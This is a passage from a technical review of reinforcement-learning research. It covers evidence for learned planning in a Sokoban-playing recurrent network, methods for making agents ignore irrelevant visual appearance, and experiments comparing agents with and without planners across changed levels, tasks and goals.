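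To test whether extra computation helps, researchers made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This let the full network solve about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, but it did not help a recurrent network without a grid.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and examined levels it solved only after six such idle steps. Without them, the network put its first box on a target about four steps too early. The extra time apparently kept it from taking a quick reward that spoiled the rest of the level.

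### Reading future moves from the network

To find out whether the network planned, Bush and colleagues trained another network of the same design and looked in it for two kinds of information about each square. One was the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if ever. The other was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. For example, if a box will travel three squares to the right, each of the three squares it leaves should be labeled "right".

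The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a network's activity. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. The probes predicted both kinds of future move far better than similar probes given the board itself. Adding the activity for neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network stored the plan for each square at the matching place in its own grid.

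Together, the labels usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy on hard levels, where taking the nearest reward does not work.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, as the experiments with untrained networks showed. Bush and colleagues therefore also studied how the plans formed and whether changing them changed the player's moves.

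### Plans that form and change

The plans formed gradually. In Bush and colleagues' examples, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and several grew at the same time. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what the network later did.

Some early plans contained mistakes that the network then corrected. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the player from reaching another box. Within a few ticks, the network switched to a longer route. In other levels, the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, and a later plan sent one of them elsewhere. These corrections are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, which is one of the three conditions for planning.

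Another condition is that plans influence actions. To test this, the researchers built levels that could be solved by a short or a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They then edited the network's activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the player then solved the level by the long route.

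For choices about the player's own path, edits to a single layer succeeded in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34% for random edits of similar size. Edits to choices about a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% for random edits. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, but in their examples the network filled in the rest of the plan to match.

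The levels in this test were simple and handmade. In ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited single planned box moves and changed the player's action as intended about half the time. The rate rose to 82% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked in any of the three other directions, and excluded pushes that would obviously get a box stuck. By the same generous measure, edits to the player's planned path worked only 21% of the time. The network therefore seems to plan mainly for the boxes and work out the player's steps to fit.

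### Levels without a player

Bush and colleagues also gave the network levels with walls, boxes and targets but no player. The network had never trained on such levels, and its actions could not affect them, but it still formed routes connecting boxes to targets. A network that had only memorized responses to familiar positions would be unlikely to do this. In some of these levels, however, the network formed a plan and then lost it many steps later, which the researchers could not explain.

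In other levels, the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and the network formed a new route around it. This resembles the case where an agent with stored long-run predictions fails when a door is closed, except that this network can see the change. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network changed its plan in some levels but not in others. They suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones. All these cases are selected examples, so they show what the network can do but not how often.

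### How planning developed during training

The researchers saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more accurate decoded plans also gained more from extra thinking time, which suggests the gain came from planning. But both measures might have risen because the network was getting better at Sokoban in general, so the edits are stronger evidence that the network used its plans.

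Taufeeque and colleagues followed a longer training run and found that most of the benefit of thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After about 200 million, the benefit held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They suggest that the network learned when to pause on medium levels, so the extra thinking steps the researchers gave it helped less.

### The method inside the network

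In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues used the 2024 network's weights to work out much of its planning method. They found that it stores its plans in particular channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and the target is on the fifth. The plan must be to push the box right from each of squares one to four. The network first marks square one, because the box is there, and square four, because it is next to the target. One set of weights then extends the route forwards to square two, and another extends it backwards to square three. The two halves meet after one round, whereas a route that grew only from the box would need three. Other weights let a route turn a corner.

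A wall on square three produces a negative number there. The weights that extend routes backwards carry this number to squares two and one, which erases the plan. A route in another direction can then take over, because the directions on each square suppress one another and the strongest wins. The researchers tested this suppression in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but both stayed active when they removed the connections between the two directions.

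The researchers also erased the memory of chosen channels at each step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 channels that held plans cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the plan channels cut it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four more separately trained networks.

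The partial transition model in these weights applies to Sokoban in general, and the network gets the map of each level from its input. It has therefore learned the kind of solution that, according to the storage argument, training should favour when visible walls vary.

The method also works on some boards larger than those in training, though not reliably. In 2024 the researchers replaced only the network's final stage, which fits only boards of the original size. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. In simple zigzag corridors it succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on larger ones, however long it ran. In the later study, strengthening the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, apparently because long routes had been fading before they were complete.

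### Is this search?

Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, valuing each and choosing the best. They could not find a stored value for each plan. The number of thinking steps a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

The later study weakens this conclusion, because it found competing routes active at once in the same network and a mechanism for choosing between them. But the choice is crude, because the strength of a route does not reflect its length, even though every move reduces the player's reward. The network usually takes shorter routes only because they are complete sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

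This still counts as planning under the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, because the network forms sequences of future pushes, rejects those that would run into an obstacle, and acts on the remaining ones. The conditions do not require it to simulate one complete future after another, as a chess program does.

### Learning when to think

The Sokoban network also learned to walk in loops that seem to serve mainly as extra time for planning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the player sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, although each step reduced its reward. Decoded plans improved about 60% faster during these loops than at other times. Adding six idle steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the player usually made the same moves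 afterwards as it had after the loop.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, studied the same choice in a network that could simulate routes explicitly. The mazes had 16 squares, with visible walls and a hidden goal, and both the walls and the goal changed every 20 seconds. After finding the goal, the agent returned to it from new starting points as often as it could. At each step it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or use a learned model to imagine up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. Imagining a route was therefore worthwhile if it saved more than 0.3 of a move on average.

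After training, the agent imagined routes on about 30% of its steps, most often at the start of a journey and far from the goal. It earned less reward when the researchers prevented this or shuffled its timing. When they forced it to imagine more routes before setting out, it needed fewer moves to reach the goal. The effect was much weaker when they withheld the results of the imagined routes, so the benefit came mostly from those results rather than the extra computing time. The 94 people who played the same game also paused longest at the start of a journey and far from the goal.

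The designers supplied the ability to simulate and trained the model to predict, so the agent learned only when to simulate, which is not learned planning in the strict sense. The experiment does show that planning can be worth the resources it uses when visible walls change. In the Sokoban studies, by contrast, training produced planning that nobody had built in.

### Which variation was responsible?

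None of the Sokoban studies can show which kind of variation made the network plan, because a new level moves the walls, targets, boxes and player all at once. Irreversible mistakes may matter as much as variation, since an agent that acts first may be unable to correct its route later.

The network's design may matter too. A grid that matches the board makes it easy to extend routes from square to square. Repeating the layers does not seem essential, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. They list the roles of network design and environment dynamics as questions for future work.

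Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled comparison in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, where they trained recurrent networks to copy the best moves in mazes of 16 squares. For three groups of networks, the walls stayed the same and only the rewards varied. In the first group, the goal moved between attempts. In the second, it also moved during an attempt. In the third, every square had a new random reward at each of six time steps, so taking the best path could mean passing up a reward now for a larger one later.

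The researchers then tried to decode where each network would be at every later step. This worked reliably only in the third group. Those networks could also do the other two tasks, but networks from the first two groups failed at the third task. The simpler tasks led to solutions with smaller weights and less activity, both of which the training favoured. Networks therefore developed a readable plan when rewards depended on place and time, but not when they only faced new goals in a fixed maze. The reason may be the storage limit described earlier. A fixed goal can be in only 16 places, but the third task sets 96 separate rewards, and no network could store an answer for every combination.

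The researchers also trained networks on the third task with new, visible walls in every attempt. These networks formed plans too, and did nearly as well as those trained in one maze. In a network trained in one maze, the connections between its representations of one step and the next matched that maze's layout. A network trained in many mazes had connections for every move that might be possible, and its input about the walls suppressed the moves that the walls blocked. Varying the layout changed how the networks planned, but they also learned to plan when it stayed the same.

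In this comparison, Jensen and colleagues had no group in which the walls changed while the goal stayed in the same place, and none in which only the appearance changed. They also trained the networks by showing them the best moves, and networks trained with reward might learn different solutions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained matched networks on each kind of variation alone and then looked for plans in all of them. Sokoban would suit such an experiment, with one network design and four training sets:

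| Training set | Walls | Targets | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Fixed | New | Fixed |
| Layout only | New | Fixed | Fixed |
| Appearance only | Fixed | Fixed | New |
| Goal and layout | New | New | Fixed |

Each set could contain 10,000 levels, as in one of the experiments by Guez and colleagues. Fixed walls would still allow enough different levels, because four targets can be placed on 40 open squares in 91,390 ways, although some of these would make the level unsolvable. Solutions would need to be equally long in every set, since longer ones give more reason to plan. The player would start from various squares, so that no network could succeed with one memorised list of moves.

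Probes alone would not be enough to compare the networks. If only the colours change, the positions of the player and boxes are enough to predict the rest of the solution, so a probe might find the future moves in a network that represents those positions but does not plan. Adding a wall would also be an unfair test, because a network trained on new goals might plan with a map stored in its weights, like the networks trained in a single maze, and the visible wall might not affect its plan.

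A better test would be to edit one step of the plan. Jensen and colleagues did something similar by stimulating a single location on a second-best path. When the stimulation was strong enough, the network's representation switched to that whole path, including steps they had not stimulated. If such an edit reorganised the rest of the route in networks trained on new layouts, but not in those trained on new goals or new colours, that would be good evidence that training on changing layouts produces planning.

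## Varying appearance: invariance and its limits

The proposed Sokoban experiment includes a training set in which only the colours change. A network trained on it has to recognise the same position in many colours, but once it can do that, it needs no new moves.

### Many images, one state

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) describes this situation as a block Markov decision process. A small set of hidden states determines what actions do, and each state s produces observations x with probability q(x | s). No observation can come from two states, so there is a perfect decoder f that maps every observation to its state. If we paint the three-by-three maze in ten colour schemes, the mouse can see 90 images, which f sorts into nine blocks, one for each square.

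The value of an action under the best policy is then

Q(x, a) = Σ p(s′ | f(x), a) · [ R(f(x), a, s′) + γ · Σ q(x′ | s′) · max Q(x′, a′) ]

where p gives the transition probabilities between hidden states. On the right-hand side, x appears only inside f(x), so all images of one square have the same values. The inner sum therefore averages identical numbers, and q drops out. What remains is the ordinary Bellman equation for nine squares. With a fixed goal, a mouse that has learned the decoder can use the 32 stored values from the original maze in every colour scheme, without looking ahead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same reduction to show that, with a good decoder, the amount of experience an agent needs depends on the number of hidden states rather than the number of images.

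The result extends to colours the mouse has never seen, provided its decoder still works on them. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a policy that is optimal in the training environments is then optimal in the new ones too. This condition is demanding, because if an eleventh scheme covered each square with an unrelated pattern, nothing in the first ten would help the mouse tell the squares apart. It would have to move around and remember what happened.

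### Shortcuts through the surface

An agent can also do well in training without learning the decoder, by using any feature that happens to correlate with reward. In an early demonstration, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) added to game images a strip of pixels that encoded an expert's most likely move. Networks trained to predict that move learned to rely on the strip. The evidence was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output.

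Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar shortcut that nobody had deliberately added. They trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and rewarded them for moving right. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and the clouds, both of which change as the player advances.

Saliency maps can mislead. In the game *Amidar*, enemies near the player seemed to have higher saliency, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) measured the relationship and found it very weak at best. Song and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they changed what the agent could see. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for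 another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

Song and colleagues also used a linear controller to explain why training permits such shortcuts. Suppose each observation contains the state twice, once in a form that is the same in every level and once in a form specific to the level. The controller can take a share α of its action from the first form and 1 − α from the second. Every value of α works equally well in a single training level, but only α = 1 works in a new one. They proved that, in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific part. Training on more appearances helps because a mixture that works in one level fails in others.

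### Four ways to discard the surface

The simplest remedy is to vary the training data without changing the loss. In a simulator, designers can randomise colours, textures and lighting in every episode. Unlike randomising the physics, this leaves the correct action unchanged. The agent still learns only from reward, but the randomised features no longer help it earn reward, so training favours policies that ignore them. *World-Gymnast* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots, using an image-editing model to add irrelevant objects to the starting images of 10% of training episodes.

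Image augmentation alters images the agent has already collected, for example by shifting, cropping or recolouring them. Each altered copy keeps the training target of the original, such as the value of an action. Some methods also penalise the network if its outputs for two copies differ. By choosing the alterations, the designer decides which features the network should ignore, and these may include ones the task depends on. For example, random recolouring would train the network to ignore colour even in a task where a red key opens the door and a blue key does not.

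Invariant prediction instead compares environments to find out what to discard. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, trained an encoder to divide each image into a shared part and a part specific to its environment. Their loss has three terms:

- the error when both parts together predict the next image
- the error when the shared part predicts the reward
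- a penalty if a classifier can tell from the shared part which environment the image came from.

The shared part therefore loses whatever identifies the environment, but it must keep more than the information that determines the current reward. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but what happens next also depends on their speeds.

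Zhang and colleagues trained a model of a simulated running cheetah with two background colours and tested it with two others. It predicted better than a model trained on the same images without grouping them by colour. The method could not work with only one training colour, because it had no way to find out which features would stay the same when the colour changed.

A fourth approach groups observations that lead to the same rewards and the same groups of later observations, whatever the agent does. This grouping is called bisimulation. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot washing dishes should treat two views of a kitchen as equivalent if only the wallpaper differs. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compare methods that replace strict groups with a distance:

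d(x₁, x₂) = c_R · |r₁ − r₂| + c_T · D(x₁, x₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that follow each observation, D uses d itself to measure how much the likely next observations differ, and c_R and c_T are weights. The loss penalises the encoder when the distance between its codes for two observations differs from d, so two pictures of the same square should get the same code.

These methods usually compute d for the agent's current policy rather than for every possible action. If the mouse goes left in green rooms and right in red ones, the same square leads to different places depending on the room's colour, so the encoder keeps the colour.

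Grouping by reward can also discard more than surface appearance. Lehnert and Littman describe a three-by-three grid where entering any square in the right-hand column brings a reward. The row never affects the reward, so an encoder can merge the squares in each column and still predict every reward. If the reward moves to a single square in the top row, the agent needs the row information the encoder discarded. An encoder trained with one goal and many colour schemes may therefore lack part of the world model that varied goals would require.

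### Does grouping help in practice?

Luo and colleagues tested five distance-based methods and two simpler ones, SAC and DeepMDP, on 370 combinations of task and distraction. SAC learned its encoder from reward alone, while DeepMDP also learned to predict the reward and the encoder's next output.

Both did well, while DBC, a widely used distance-based method, did worst overall. Other design choices often mattered more than the distance. For example, on one task with irrelevant noise in the inputs, DeepMDP's average score rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000 when the researchers normalised its codes.

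They then trained separate encoders with the distance loss alone to see how well it removed distractions. It removed some, but learning to predict the next code worked better. Learning to predict can therefore help an agent cope with varied appearances, even if the agent never uses the predictions to choose an action.

The study also casts doubt on earlier evidence, because many papers had tested their methods against greyscale video backgrounds, which were hardly more difficult than a plain background. Random noise in each background pixel was the hardest of the six image conditions.

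### World models that learn the wallpaper

Prediction helps less if the agent has to predict the whole image. DreamerV3, a widely used world model, compresses each image into a code and learns to reconstruct the image from that code. It then trains a policy on imagined sequences of codes, which is background planning. The reconstruction loss sums the errors over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object that matters.

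In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) tested DreamerV3 on a small shape against a background of random video frames. The agent's actions changed the shape's type, size and colour, while its position jumped at random. Position was useless for prediction, but DreamerV3 encoded it almost exactly. A classifier could identify the type of shape from DreamerV3's encoding 69% of the time. After the model had predicted 15 steps ahead, accuracy fell to 29%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

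StarWM learns which parts of the image to attend to and models the dynamics using only those parts. It learns this by working out which action came between two images and by telling the next image from an unrelated one. After 15 imagined steps, a classifier could still identify the shape more than 99% of the time.

The researchers also trained agents to make a simulated figure walk in front of video backgrounds. The table gives average scores out of 1,000. Agents trained three times as long when the videos played in order as they did in the other two conditions.

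| World model | Plain background | Video in order | Random video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 954 | 327 | 517 |
| R2-Dreamer, which does not reconstruct images | – | 936 | 158 |
| StarWM | 944 | 905 | 851 |

R2-Dreamer's results show that removing reconstruction is only a partial solution. The method worked well with a video that changed smoothly but failed when the frames came in random order.

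Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, found a similar loss across six tasks. DreamerV3 averaged 777 with plain backgrounds and 397 with random ones. Their own version, which masks parts of the image before encoding it, averaged 708 with plain backgrounds and 490 with random ones, so it lost less to the distractions but did worse than DreamerV3 without them.

Distractions can also harm agents that plan at decision time. LeWM predicts codes instead of pixels and chooses actions by comparing candidate action sequences. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles at the edges of LeWM's images. LeWM's success rate at moving an arm to a target fell to 7%, from the 86% its developers had reported, and its success rate at pushing a block into place fell from 96% to 1%. The rectangles did not change which actions were best, but they impaired the model that the planner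 relied on.

Byrd and colleagues split the code into a part that actions affect and a part they do not, and planned with only the first part. With the rectangles present, their agent succeeded 48% of the time at reaching and 87% at pushing. On clean images it succeeded 61% and 78% of the time, less than LeWM.

Something an agent cannot control, such as a fixed target, may still be essential to its task. When a simulated arm had to reach such a target in front of an ordered video, StarWM scored 391. It scored 789 when the researchers also trained its attention to predict reward. In a task where the agent catches a ball in a cup, the same change raised the score from 114 to 304, still far below the 948 StarWM scored with a plain background.

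### Robots that act from images and instructions

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests them by changing one of seven factors at a time, including the lighting, the background, the camera and the wording of the instruction.

A model described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) performed well under most surface changes on this test. New lighting reduced its success rate by 1.6 percentage points, new backgrounds by 1.1 and sensor noise by 0.5. Moving the camera reduced it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%. This was still a change of appearance, because the objects and the effects of the robot's movements stayed the same. But ignoring a feature was not enough, since the robot had to work out again where each object was. *VLA Models Are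 More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) likewise traces most of the loss under visual changes to the way these models represent space.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of policy on 28 simulated tasks, after training them on demonstrations without any changes. ACT is a small model trained only on these tasks, while π0.5 is a larger model that had already learned from images and text on the web. Visual changes reduced the average success rate by about 29 points for ACT and by 8 to 10 points for π0.5. Web training may explain the difference, but π0.5 also had a lower success rate to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

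Rewording the instruction had the opposite result. It lowered ACT's success rate by less than one point and π0.5's by between 19 and 24. A paraphrase changes how the goal looks to the agent but not the goal itself, so ideally it would not affect performance. But Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT was barely affected because it ignores instructions, since replacing the instruction with random words or one for a different task also hardly changed its success rate.

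So an agent can pass an invariance test because it has discarded too much information. A fair test also needs changes that should alter the agent's behaviour, such as an instruction to pick up a different object on the table.

### Varied looks and memorised levels

Changing the appearance may still encourage planning indirectly when the layout changes too. Suppose a mouse trains in 100 mazes, each with its own wallpaper. It can memorize a route for each wallpaper and ignore the layout of the walls. If the wallpaper changes at random in every episode, it no longer identifies the maze, so the mouse has to use the layout.

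The mouse could then learn a general method for finding routes, or it could recognise each maze by a distinctive corner and keep using stored routes. New wallpaper removes one way of identifying a maze, but storing every route becomes impractical only when there are many layouts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which standard agents needed many thousands of environments before they could handle new ones.

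The *Sonic* experiment supports the first step of this argument, since agents did better on new levels without the scoreboard. But Song and colleagues did not look for plans inside their networks, and an agent could improve on new levels by reacting to obstacles as they appear. Procgen does not isolate the effect of varying appearance, because its levels change layouts and backgrounds together.

### When looks predict the dynamics

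All these methods can hurt performance when appearance carries information about how the world works. For example, the robot that had to cross dry and icy floors does best if it can recognise ice by sight and shorten its steps only there. Suppose its designers trained it in a simulator that chose the floor's colour and friction independently. Colour would not predict friction, so the robot would learn to ignore it. On real floors, it would then have to take short steps everywhere or spend time testing each floor.

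In the block decision process, ice and tarmac are different hidden states because the same step has different results on them. Treating their colours as irrelevant puts both states into one block, which can lead to failure rather than just a slow crossing. In the fork experiment by Yamin and colleagues, an agent without memory always succeeded when it could see which controls applied, but usually failed when it could not.

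The four methods treat such a cue differently. Randomised textures and recolouring destroy it. Invariant prediction tends to remove it if ice appears in only one of the training environments, because the cue then identifies the environment. Bisimulation keeps it if the training data include steps on both surfaces, since those steps lead to different places. A loss that only rewards identifying the robot's action might discard it if the action is equally easy to recognise on either surface.

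Designers can avoid the problem by randomising only features that are independent of the physics. They might vary the colour of the walls and the angle of the light, but keep ice both shiny and slippery. Song and colleagues suggest that in meta-reinforcement learning, when the level-specific part of an image matters, learning to separate it from the rest could help an agent identify its task and adapt faster.

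## Planning and non-planning agents compared across kinds of change

It is hard to establish that training has produced a planner, but easier to test whether a planner would have helped, because researchers can build one. They give one agent a model of its environment and a way to plan with it, leave both out of another agent, and compare the two after something changes. These experiments show which changes the agent with a planner handles better, and where planners also fail. They do not show that training on any kind of change creates planning, since the designers supplied the planner.

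### New levels in Procgen

The main comparison comes from *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021). Its planner was MuZero, which learns to predict rewards, values and its own likely actions, and searches a tree of possible moves before it acts. The researchers compared it with a Q-learning agent they built with the same network design and method of replaying past experience, but without a model or search.

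Both agents trained on 500 levels of each Procgen game and then played new levels. Scores range from 0, the lowest possible in a game, to 1, the highest.

| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs the image | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also tells real future images from unrelated ones | 0.63 |
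| MuZero that also predicts its own later codes | 0.64 |

The second agent learned to predict five steps ahead but did not use its predictions to choose actions. It still closed nearly two thirds of the gap between Q-learning and MuZero, so most of MuZero's lead seems to come from what a network learns about the game by learning to predict. The remaining 0.05 comes from using the model. Not all of that benefit is planning in the strict sense, because MuZero also learns from the results of its searches, which is background planning. Anand and colleagues add that looking one step ahead may be enough in these games.

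The last three agents were also trained on prediction tasks that did not depend on reward, which is called self-supervision. Ordinary MuZero has to predict only what matters for reward, and its model was vague. In the game *Chaser*, the researchers converted the models' codes back into images. The ordinary model's images showed the player's exact position in the present frame but not in predicted frames. When the model had also learned to reconstruct images, its predicted frames continued to show the player's position for several steps.

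Learning to predict through self-supervision helped agents more when their training was more varied. It barely helped agents that trained on only 10 levels, but it helped a lot with 100 or more.

We cannot tell which kind of variety was responsible, because Procgen changes layouts and backgrounds together. A better model might have helped the agents find new routes, or it might have helped them recognise familiar objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. In experiments with distracting backgrounds, learning to predict helped even agents that never planned, which supports the second possibility.

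### New tasks for a robot arm

A planner should have a clear advantage when only the reward changes, because its model of the dynamics is still correct. Atkeson and Santamaria found this advantage in *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997), where agents learned to swing a pendulum upright. The model-based methods needed less data and adapted efficiently when the goal changed.

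Anand and colleagues tested the same idea with Meta-World's robot arm. When the task stayed the same and only the target moved, Q-learning and MuZero both succeeded almost every time, though MuZero learned more steadily and from less data. In the harder tests, agents trained on 10 tasks (the ML-10 benchmark) or 45 tasks (ML-45), attempted entirely new tasks without practice, and then practised those new tasks for 10 million steps.

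| Benchmark and agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10, Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| ML-10, MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| ML-10, MuZero with image reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| ML-45, Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| ML-45, MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| ML-45, MuZero with image reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

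Without practice on the new tasks, MuZero did better than Q-learning but still failed at most of them. After practice on the ML-45 test tasks, its lead disappeared. Self-supervision made little difference, although it had helped a lot in Procgen.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons. MuZero's data came from pursuing the training tasks. A robot that has practised opening drawers has mostly seen movements that help open drawers, so its model may be wrong about the movements a new task requires. The training tasks also determined what the model learned to represent, so it may have left out features that matter only for new tasks.

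The agent also had to discover the new reward before it could plan for it, and a correct model of the arm does not help with that. MuZero received only the last 15 frames, which gave it little evidence of what the new task was. The researchers suspect that finding the reward may have been a bigger obstacle than any fault in the model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well MuZero would have planned if it had been given the new reward.

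These tests change part of the dynamics as well as the reward, because the new tasks include objects that the robot has not handled before. Anand and colleagues' description of the tests as a change of reward in a fixed world is therefore not quite accurate.

### When the data come from one goal

A newer study, *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), tests the first of these explanations more directly. The researchers took world models trained on recordings of experts pursuing one goal and used them to plan for another goal in the same world.

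In Push-T, one of the original tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a particular position. In a new version, Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. This needs only simple movement, and the agent has seen all the positions and movements before, but their combination is new. In the recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, while in Avoid-T it may have to move away.

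A model can fit such recordings perfectly without learning what actions do. If experts always follow the policy π, then the model

T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

makes no errors on their recordings, although it ignores the action a. Suppose we record the mouse that always walks right through its four rooms. A model that predicts "the next room to the right" is correct every time, whatever action we feed into it. If the food then moves to the first room, a planner with this model will conclude that no action leads back there.

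To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues replaced the recorded action with other familiar actions and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the experts' goal strongly constrained what they did. We would expect this low sensitivity if the model was partly predicting the expert's next move, though it does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

The benchmark has eight new versions of four tasks. The researchers checked that every position, angle and action in each version was individually within the range of the training data. They then measured how well planners reached states 25 steps ahead. They gave some models the true positions of the objects to separate errors about dynamics from errors in interpreting images.

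With true positions, planners did as well as before, or better, when the new goal involved only free movement. They did worse whenever it involved contact with an object, and the models' prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as on the original task. Nam and colleagues' explanation is that when the agent is not touching the block, its movement does not depend on where the block is, so a model can reuse what it has learned about movement for any block position. During contact, the result of a push depends on the agent, the block and the action together, and the model may never have seen the new combination.

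Models that worked from images sometimes failed even at free movement. In one new task, set in the two-room world that Sobal and colleagues designed, the agent had to follow a triangular route. The image-based models predicted this route more accurately than the original journeys but planned it less well. Their planners chose actions by comparing the encoding of the predicted state with the encoding of the goal, and similar encodings did not always mean nearby positions.

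The planners also carried out all 25 moves before observing the environment again. A planner that did so after every move might have recovered from some of its errors. Nam and colleagues did not test any agent without a planner, so we don't know whether one would have done better. A policy trained on the same recordings would have had the same gaps in its training data.

### Exploring before there is a reward

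If data from one goal produce a biased model, an agent could explore before it has any goal. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) tried this with MuZero and a matched Q-learning agent in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*. In the first stage, the agents received a reward only for novelty, measured as one network's error in predicting the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The error was large for images unlike those the agent had seen before. In the second stage, the agents learned ordinary tasks.

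The researchers combined the two kinds of agent in different ways. For example, after MuZero had explored, Q-learning could take over the parts of the network that the two shared. The table gives results for the survival game *Crafter* after 1 million steps with the game's own reward. The score averages success rates over 22 achievements, with extra weight for difficult ones, while the reward mostly counts achievements in an episode.

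| Agent that explored | Agent that learned the tasks | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| MuZero | Q-learning | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Q-learning | MuZero | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | MuZero | 4.4 | 8.5 |

Using MuZero in both stages clearly worked best. But MuZero also unlocked more achievements while exploring, so it had better experience to learn from as well as a model. To separate these contributions, Walker and colleagues reset parts of the network between the stages. Performance fell when they reset the dynamics model, and fell further when they also reset the policy from the exploration stage, which MuZero uses to choose which moves to search first. MuZero therefore benefited from transferring both the model and the policy.

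In RoboDesk, a simulated arm explored a desk and then learned nine separate tasks at the same desk. Exploring with MuZero gave better results than exploring with Q-learning. Compared with training MuZero from scratch, exploring with it first saved time, mainly on tasks with several steps or difficult handling, but did not improve the final success rate.

In Meta-World, where the second stage had new objects, the benefit was small. MuZero with exploration was ahead of MuZero trained from scratch only for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. The agents that started from Q-learning's exploration did worse than the one trained from scratch. Walker and colleagues think this is because only knowledge of the arm carried over.

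The researchers conclude that a model gives a bigger advantage when the environment stays the same. This fits the contrast with Meta-World, but the largest benefit was in *Crafter*, which generates a new map for every episode, rather than in RoboDesk. The researchers suggest that the varied maps helped the agent learn something more general. If so, training in a world with fixed rules and varied layouts may best prepare an agent for a new reward, but this is only a guess because the three environments differ in many other ways.

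In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 artificial rewards for exploring to find which kind of exploration builds the most reusable model. All the agents were based on DreamerV3. Curiosity rewards, such as those for experiences the model predicts badly, worked best overall. On 25 movement tasks, many of the agents that had explored without a task reward matched agents trained on the task itself. In a fast version of *Crafter*, the best of them reached 51% of the task-trained agents' performance.

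In the *Crafter* experiment, more practice inside the model could improve an agent's first attempts but make it worse at adapting afterwards. Keller and colleagues tested only agents with a model, so their results concern how to collect data for a model, not whether to have one.

### When the reward changes in one place

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a test for artificial agents that resembles the revaluation experiments on people. LoCA stands for local change adaptation.

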